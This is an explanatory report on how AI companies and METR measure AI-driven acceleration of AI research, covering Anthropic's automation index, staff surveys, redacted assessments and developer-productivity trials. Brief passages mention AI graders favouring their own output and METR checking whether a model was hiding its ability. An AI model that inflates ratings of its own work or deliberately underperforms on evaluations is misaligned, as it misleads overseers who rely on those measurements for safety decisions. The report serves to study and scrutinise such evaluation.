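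Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads. That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. For example, it might find and fix a fault in a data pipeline, test the repair, and ask an engineer whether to deploy it. According to Infobae, every task in the index had some human involvement.

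The index weights each task by the human working time it represents, so a 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks. It also measures a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's rates cover only tasks that researchers delegated. If researchers delegated half their work and agents completed 46% of that half, agents would complete 23% of all the work. Anthropic's 26% therefore doesn't mean Claude is less successful than OpenAI's agents.

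The definition of "leads" can also make a small change look large. If Claude went from doing 45% of every task to 55%, the index would jump from zero to 100%, although Claude had taken over only another tenth of the work. Part of the rise since February may come from tasks that crossed this threshold. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and earlier tests with AI graders showed signs that models favour their own output.

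Anthropic (2026) had used a related method on customers' conversations in its *Economic Index* report. It asked Claude to read anonymised transcripts from November 2025 and judge how complex each task was, how independently Claude had worked and whether it had succeeded. Anthropic found that success fell as the estimated human time increased. This fits the pattern in OpenAI's data, but Claude rated both success and human time from the same transcript. A long, unsuccessful conversation may make a task look harder than it was, which would exaggerate the relationship.

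### How far internal results fall below benchmark estimates

Naam compares the internal results with the horizons that benchmarks would predict for the same companies' models. METR hasn't measured a horizon for every new model, so he estimates the missing ones from the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's data, a gain of about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

| Company and success rate | Internal work | Estimate based on benchmarks | Ratio |
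|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 80% | about 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |
| OpenAI, 80% | 16 minutes (adjusted) | about 9 hours | 33 |
| OpenAI, 50% | about 2 hours 13 minutes | about 35 to 88 hours | 16 to 40 |

Multiplying Naam's internal horizons by his ratios gives the benchmark estimates at 80%. His 16-minute figure for OpenAI already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools agents used.

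The bottom row uses the October curve for OpenAI's work and, for the benchmark, an assumed 50% horizon of four to ten times the 80% horizon, as METR's different analyses of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest. The gap is therefore probably smaller at 50% than at 80%, but its size depends heavily on the shape of the benchmark curve. METR's minimum of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is about seven times OpenAI's 50% figure, and that comparison needs no extrapolation on the benchmark side.

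Naam's chart gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, already 15 times his adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, so converting index points into hours isn't the main source of the gap. The internal OpenAI figure is less certain. The October curve also gives 16 minutes, without Naam's adjustment, but rounding in OpenAI's two rates could move that result anywhere between about 12 and 21 minutes, so the match is weak support for his figure.

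Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. The calculation from OpenAI's published rates also shows slow growth at 80%, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but far from stagnant. The 50% figure is better supported, since 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks succeeded in October, while the 80% horizon lies far below the range of the data used here.

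A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If internal horizons doubled as fast as METR reports for its benchmark, they would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. Doubling every five months, they would take about two years. Naam's comparison is a strong objection to treating benchmark hours as hours of real research, but it doesn't show that progress in real research will stop.

### Why the gap is so large

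People who know a project work much faster than METR's outside testers. Naam cites an expected difference of up to tenfold, and METR found that contractors took about 5 to 19 times as long as maintainers on a few jobs. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own specialists would need, a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps of 33 and 41 to about three and four. Familiarity with the project would explain much less of the gaps if the companies estimate the time for a typical engineer who is new to it.

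Internal tasks are also messier than METR's. Kwa and colleagues estimated that each additional point on METR's messiness scale lowers success by eight percentage points. At that rate, if internal tasks were three points messier, success on tasks of a given length could fall from 80% to 56%. If success declined with task length as gradually as it does for Opus 4.6, this would make the 80% horizon about seven times shorter.

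A tenfold effect from expertise and a sevenfold effect from messiness would together explain a 70-fold gap, more than Naam found. Both estimates come from older models and small samples, and the two effects overlap. Specialists are fast partly because they already know how the project works, and agents struggle because a short request may leave this out. GPT-5 likewise did worse on GDPval when OpenAI shortened the instructions. Even so, the calculation shows that ordinary differences between tests and workplaces could produce a gap this large.

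Ambiguous and impossible requests lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 10% of the requests in OpenAI's October data were impossible for any agent. An observed success rate of 72% would then correspond to 80% on the possible tasks. On the October curve, this correction would double the 80% horizon from 16 to 32 minutes but raise the 50% horizon by only about a third, to three hours. Rough estimates of human time have a similar effect because they flatten the curve. This is another reason to give the 50% comparison more weight.

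The standard for success also differs. An agent in a benchmark usually has nobody to ask, so it can make a mistake, correct it and still pass. A researcher who sees the same mistake may step in immediately, and the agent then can't finish without help. In that respect, OpenAI's rates may understate what agents can do.

But a classifier may also count a task as a success before anyone notices a mistake. TechRadar reports that work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index had a similar weakness. A classifier that has the researcher's reaction to the work has better evidence than that judge had, but it still can't detect an error that nobody has found.

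The trend is especially hard to interpret because researchers may delegate harder tasks as models improve. In a hypothetical example, agents improve from 40% to 70% on easy three-hour tasks and from 5% to 30% on hard ones. If 80% of delegated tasks remain easy, the overall success rate rises from 33% to 62%. If the share of easy tasks falls from 80% to 40%, the overall rate rises only to 46%, which is less than half the gain even though the agents improved by the same amount.

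A company could separate the agents' progress from changes in what staff delegate by keeping a representative sample of March's tasks, restoring the files and tools as they were, and giving the same requests to October's agents. It could also ask several researchers to estimate how long each task would take a person and to check the outcomes without knowing which model did the work. This test would cover much less work than the full record of staff use.

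## How expert impressions are collected and used in safety decisions

An expert impression is a skilled user's judgement of a model's ability, formed by using it without a fixed test. OpenAI's researchers, for example, can say whether an agent's work still looked sound a week later, which the company's records of staff use can't show. Evaluators collect impressions in ways that range from reading online posts to running structured panels. Anthropic has relied on expert impressions when deciding whether its models had crossed a safety threshold.

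### Users' reports after a release

After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) published a long collection of users' reactions, grouped by how favourable they were. Most were negative. He summarised the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

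People with difficult, clearly defined problems were the happiest. One said the model had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Several others liked it only as a helper that took its instructions from another company's model. The media company Every, which tests new models on its own work before release, reported that nobody in its team of 30 loved this one and that nobody who tried it switched back to it. The team found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too early on large coding projects.

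GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on benchmarks. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, though it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. It was level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with", so the users had noticed a real weakness that the headline scores did not show.

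A collection of user posts can't show how common a problem is. People who are delighted or annoyed are more likely to post, and those who post use the model for different work at different settings. One user said the model refused his mathematics requests at first but became good after an update, so some complaints may be about a version that no longer exists. Evaluators can use these reports to decide what to test next, but not to estimate a success rate.

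### Evaluators' impressions beside a score

METR uses its own staff's impressions to check its measurements. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The staff also thought the model was slightly better than GPT-5. If they had found it far more capable, METR would have had reason to suspect that the test was faulty or that the model was hiding its ability.

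METR also scored by hand the model's attempts at two software projects, each of which would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to watch the stars. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, although one of its attempts at the stargazing program got further than GPT-5 did.

From this evidence and the long-run trend, METR estimated that OpenAI's models would have a horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It concluded that the models were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, a speedup it treated as one of two early signs of catastrophic risk. This conclusion also depended on impressions from everyday use. METR had seen agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, so it treated the horizon as an upper limit on their practical ability.

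The forecast covered only OpenAI, but it shows how soon such an assessment can become outdated. In May 2026, six months after the report, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

Several of the other assumptions came from OpenAI, which assured METR, for instance, that it knew of no evidence contradicting the results and had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not verify these statements. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the text, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

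An impression is a separate check only if the evaluator forms it before seeing the score. Someone who already knows that a model scored slightly higher than its predecessor will easily believe that the new model feels slightly better. Writing down impressions first would take very little effort.

### Surveys and interviews

In a survey, everyone answers the same question, so researchers can compare the answers and repeat the survey later. The wording matters a lot. METR (2026) published a survey in May that asked people separately how AI tools had changed the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. An engineer who can make five charts in the time one used to take is five times as fast, but if only two are worth having, the value has doubled.

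The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported change in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR also asked the same question about different dates. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. METR found the answers mostly consistent with one another, but they could still be inaccurate, because a respondent can inflate every answer by the same factor.

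OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents, rather than asking about speed. This wording makes people think about a hypothetical trade.

An interviewer can ask what a person means by "twice as productive", which tasks they have in mind and what they would have done without AI. This can reveal that two people who gave the same number were answering different questions. But interviews take more time per person, so evaluators usually speak to fewer people, often ones the company has suggested. Interviewers can also steer the answers without meaning to.

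### Formal elicitation

Engineers and risk analysts have long used stricter procedures to get numbers from experts when they have too little data. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert first answers alone. A facilitator then shares the answers and reasons anonymously with the group, and the experts revise their estimates, often over several rounds. Answering alone keeps a senior or confident person from influencing everyone's first estimate. Exchanging reasons lets the experts correct misunderstandings and share facts that others lacked.

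The facilitator still has to combine the final answers. Suppose three experts have each estimated how much faster AI progress has become. The simplest method is to weight their estimates equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which experts also answer test questions whose answers the facilitator already knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

| Expert | Estimate | Equal weights | Weights from test questions |
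|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 times | 33% | 60% |
| B | 2 times | 33% | 30% |
| C | 3 times | 33% | 10% |
| Combined (weighted geometric mean) | | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

With a threshold at a doubled pace, the choice of weights decides whether the group thinks the company has reached it.

Good questions for testing experts' judgement are hard to find, because nobody knows the true speed-up even afterwards. Experts could instead forecast things that can be checked within months, such as the benchmark scores of a company's next model or whether an agent will get stuck on a project. Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions of this kind before their research trials, and a record of many such predictions would show whose judgement to trust. METR tried organised forecasting on a related question in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, but AI companies have so far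 based their safety decisions mainly on surveys and interviews.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model that describes the model's tests and risks. One of its safety thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. At first, Anthropic used automated tests to show that its models were below this threshold. By late 2025, the models scored close to the maximum on all of these tests, so Anthropic gave more weight to the opinions of heavy users.

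| Model | Staff surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None thought so | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Five at first said yes, or likely within three months; none after follow-up questions | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One said yes; four gave it an even chance within three months | About 4 times (geometric mean) |

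The question in the Opus 4.5 survey was whether the model could completely automate the job. In the later surveys, it was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement, allowing for three months of improvements to the harness and tools. That standard is easier to meet, which may explain some of the increase in positive answers.

Anthropic had good reason to follow up with the five people who thought Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, because some of them had also said that it couldn't handle week-long tasks or had hardly made them more productive. Anthropic found that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. But it followed up only with people whose answers suggested that the model was dangerous, so the count could only go down. The other 11 might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. A fairer follow-up would have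 included everyone, or a random sample from both groups.

Small samples leave further doubt even when everyone surveyed agrees. If none of 18 randomly chosen heavy users thinks a model has crossed the threshold, up to 15% of all heavy users could still think it has, by the same calculation that applies to repeated runs of an agent. The heaviest users also may not be typical of staff.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on one of these surveys, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the published results weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had shared some non-public evidence with METR through other projects. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the public got only a summary of the survey, so readers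 couldn't judge the wording.

METR's other, more fundamental objection was that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace any single researcher. An agent that writes all the code but chooses poor experiments can't do the whole job, but it may let each researcher run several times as many experiments. Even a unanimous "no" to the question about replacement therefore doesn't rule out a large speedup.

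The productivity figures address that possibility more directly, but their meaning is unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines the fourfold figure. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would get as much done without AI if every technical employee worked four times as many hours with no loss of energy. The article considers this very unlikely. A respondent may instead have meant that the tasks they hand to Claude go four times as fast, which is a much weaker claim if those tasks take up half the week. In *wunan's shortform*, the commentator wunan doubted that the median gain was even twofold, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

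### The threshold of a doubled pace

Anthropic's newer threshold concerns the speed of progress instead of the replacement of a worker. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models improve, has two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes them as follows:

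1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other resources.

The words "or expects" mean that Anthropic can reach the threshold before the doubling shows up in its data. For the first condition, the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as the baseline, because a company that improved unusually slowly for a while could double its pace just by catching up.

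In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the report, according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but it said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

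Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is correct but gives readers very little idea of how near the threshold is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

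### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR wrote that review during a much larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

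METR could draw on several kinds of evidence, listed in long extracts published by Zvi:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained and ran its models, and how much computing power it used
- staff numbers, and records of who had contributed to which advances
- counts of code written by the whole company and by some research teams
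- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out the most sensitive topics

Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR's team and did some of the analysis. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on this subject. It could hardly have understood so much data in 11 weeks without them, but its view of the company therefore depended heavily on two employees. METR described its source of information as relatively narrow, and Anthropic denied a small number of its requests for data.

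### What METR measured

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on this index in one year as in the previous two.

The calculation includes three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier Anthropic system card put the factor at about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9, according to Zvi. An outsider who had data only on the released models could have concluded that one of them, Mythos, was an isolated jump.

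METR repeated the calculation with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and got factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Most were near two, according to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. But when METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing it with them would understate its progress.

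METR was also confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. The company used more computing power each year, as it had before.

### What METR judged

METR had to weigh different kinds of evidence to judge why progress sped up and whether the faster pace extends to work that programs can't score, because an index of benchmark scores doesn't show either.

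| Finding | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Statistical fit to benchmark scores |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Judgement of most METR staff on the project |
| Share of the acceleration that is due to AI | About 80% | Judgement, with substantial uncertainty |
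| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Self-reports by its users |
| Obstacles that would stop faster progress within 12 months | No evidence of significant ones | Judgement that changed several times |

The range from 1.3 to 3 covers the values that would not surprise METR after considering everything, including evidence that it can't publish. It is not a confidence interval. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, in which uncutnews.ch reposts METR's text in German, says that most of the staff on the project now favour a doubling, which implies some disagreement within the team.

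METR lists reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's practical effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI has begun to settle problems that had been open for decades even though its test scores are not rising much faster than before. The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025.

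METR's 80% also refers to the extra pace in October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI's contribution has grown since then. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could explain the start but not why the faster pace lasted. The change also came around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help, but this timing is weak evidence on its own, since AI companies change many things in any given month.

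One researcher said in the interviews that people could now give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked, and that this had led to very promising directions. Staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people, and that AI did little research entirely on its own. These accounts are useful evidence of how AI speeds up research, but they can't establish a figure such as 80%.

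### What being 12 times as productive would mean

Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR collected this figure through interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

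The polls are weaker evidence than even the small surveys in the system cards. People chose whether to answer, and those with access to the newest model may be unusually keen on it. A few very high answers can also raise an average considerably. In the Opus 4.5 survey, respondents reported a mean gain of 3.2 times, although half reported 2 times or less.

Twelvefold productivity and a twofold pace of progress are not necessarily in conflict, as Cotra shows with a simple model. Better algorithms and more training compute both improve a company's models, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Written as a formula, the overall pace compared with the past is

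pace = (s × √L + c) / (s + c)

where L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour, and s and c are the contributions that algorithms and training compute made to progress before AI helped. Cotra thinks that doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that c is between half of s and equal to it.

| Productivity with AI (L) | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
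|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 to 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Even if every respondent was right, the fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview would therefore have left Anthropic below its threshold, though a twelvefold gain would have put it above.

The model leaves out that good ideas get harder to find. When AI speeds up the search, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner and need more labour to keep the same pace. With this included, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would by now require a labour gain of about 10 times, which she finds surprisingly close to what the staff report. But she calls the estimate very uncertain, and her range before the last adjustment was 4 to 9. The match adds only a little support, because self-reports from 5 to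 15 would have seemed to fit about as well.

Counting code gives a more cautious figure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his modelling, and only Claude has checked the mathematics. His figure is a minimum for coding agents in the second quarter, so the gain could have been larger with the better models available in October, but his figure doesn't support a number as high as 12.

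A year earlier, METR had treated a more than tenfold speed-up of researchers as an early sign of catastrophic risk. If the staff were right, they would also have passed that level. METR has not drawn that conclusion and describes the self-reports as hard to interpret.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible obstacles to faster progress and most of its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR kept the right to disclose the removals, to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

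Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up the research, and that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

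The safety reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help others speed up their own. But the details were also commercially valuable to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains which deletion. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw what they wanted to see. But METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which had more than one plausible interpretation, so a second group with the same access might have reached a different figure. Naam complains that Anthropic's released data on how its agents are used is less detailed than OpenAI's, so he could make little use of Anthropic's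 data when he compared real work with benchmarks.

### Other readings of the same graph

Critics have focused on the index because it is the part they can see. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. Both figures are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but below two, so whether the index alone shows a doubled pace depends on whether the data are read as a jump or a steeper line.

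Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR did not rely mainly on the scores. According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This answers Ord's objection only for people who trust METR's reading of evidence they haven't seen. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he ended up convinced.

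The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different objection, about the cause, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year. The blogger points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in 2024 but did by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited later from the same training method.

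This is the strongest challenge to the 80% figure, because either a delayed change in training or help from AI could produce the bend in the graph. It also fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. The two causes should have different effects over time, because a new training method would raise the pace once, whereas growing help from AI should keep raising it. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased again, but the parts that Anthropic removed include details of METR's reasons for ruling out other causes.

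Anthropic's stated position changed within weeks. At the start of November, it said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic agreed in a later filing, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. Under its own policy, it should already have had stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development.

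## How far expert impressions depart from measured results

Staff at an AI company can estimate how productive a model makes them, but nobody can check the estimate against the same work done without the model. A randomized trial can supply that comparison. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked software developers how much AI would speed them up, timed their work, and then asked how much AI had helped.

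### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR ran the trial between February and June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each job, whether they could use AI. Because they listed each job before the flip, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI.

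The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

To estimate the effect, METR fitted the equation

ln T = α + β × A + δ × ln F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which allows for some tasks being harder than others. The change in time is e^β − 1. Here β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI.

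| Who estimated, and when | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, without seeing the results | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, without seeing the results | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The developers, before each task | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers had used the tools for months, but their estimate had moved only four percentage points towards the measured result. Tasks took about 50% longer than they believed.

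The slowdown is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It was measured from working times that the developers reported themselves, but screen recordings gave a similar result. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports. The developers knew how long they had worked but misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI.

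Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI helped least on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The developers' overconfidence in AI probably contributed too, since they could have stopped using it if they had realised it was slowing them down.

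Some developers may have knowingly accepted working more slowly because it was more comfortable. Several said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. That would explain why they liked the tool, but not why they thought it had saved them a fifth of their time.

Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, developers hired through Upwork wrote a small standard program 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The task was short, self-contained and started from scratch, which suited the AI of the time much better than work on a developer's own million-line codebase. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants,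 found more positive results for perceived productivity than for objective measurements, which were more often neutral or negative. It warns that the two may not measure the same thing, so this difference doesn't show how often users overestimate their gains.

### The follow-up, and the people who refused to take part

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. By then agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. METR (2026) published the results in February.

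| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers moved by 37 points, from a slowdown to a speed-up. (The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) wrongly describes this estimate as essentially unchanged.) However, both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

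The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

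Leaving out one task of that kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI shortens nine of a developer's ten tasks by 4% each and cuts the tenth from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving is 4%. The average saving across all ten is 23%, calculated from logarithms as in the equation above.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and its progress report for the period says that the new data suggest "material acceleration". It is hard to establish how much too low the estimates are. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using values chosen to favour AI, which raises the figure to about 20%. The missing developers could have gained more than that, but an outsider can't tell because the data don't include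 them.

Some developers in the second trial also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long a single task took. The slowdown measured in 2025 therefore no longer describes current AI tools, and METR has no equally reliable figure to replace it. The 2025 result is still good evidence of how wrong experienced users can be about their own speed.

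### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

A cheaper method uses the records that coding agents leave behind. In another study published in February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, it calculated

time-savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The time spent with AI was the total of the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, GPT-5 estimated from a shortened transcript how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts. The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

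To check the AI's estimates, METR compared them with 34 made by people. The AI's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones and usually higher, partly because the AI tended to count an agent's work as successful if the user just closed the session. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could count a retry of a failed task as new work.

METR also asked several of the staff, at the end of a working day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. Every answer was below the central estimate METR had calculated for that person from the transcripts. METR considers these transcript-based estimates a soft upper limit on the true speedup.

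Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates of the engineering effort behind OpenAI's Codex. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something different, so the time needed to reproduce everything by hand overstates what they gained from AI.

### Where the errors come from

Users see how long a task takes with AI, but they have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. The developers in the trial could rank tasks, but they overestimated how much time AI would save overall. Their forecasts of each task's length correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They also had some sense of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them most where they expected to save the least.

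Memory probably makes this worse. One developer was sure that AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar task, while another recalled wasting at least an hour before deleting everything the AI had written. Small delays for checking and waiting are easier to forget. Someone who saves three hours on one task and loses 25 minutes on each of ten others has lost over an hour overall, but may mainly remember the three hours saved. Becker and colleagues didn't test memory separately, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the developers were almost equally optimistic before they started.

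People may also judge their productivity by how much appears on the screen. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), respondents who accepted more lines of AI-written code at once tended to feel more productive. They may have been faster, but they may also have been checking the code less.

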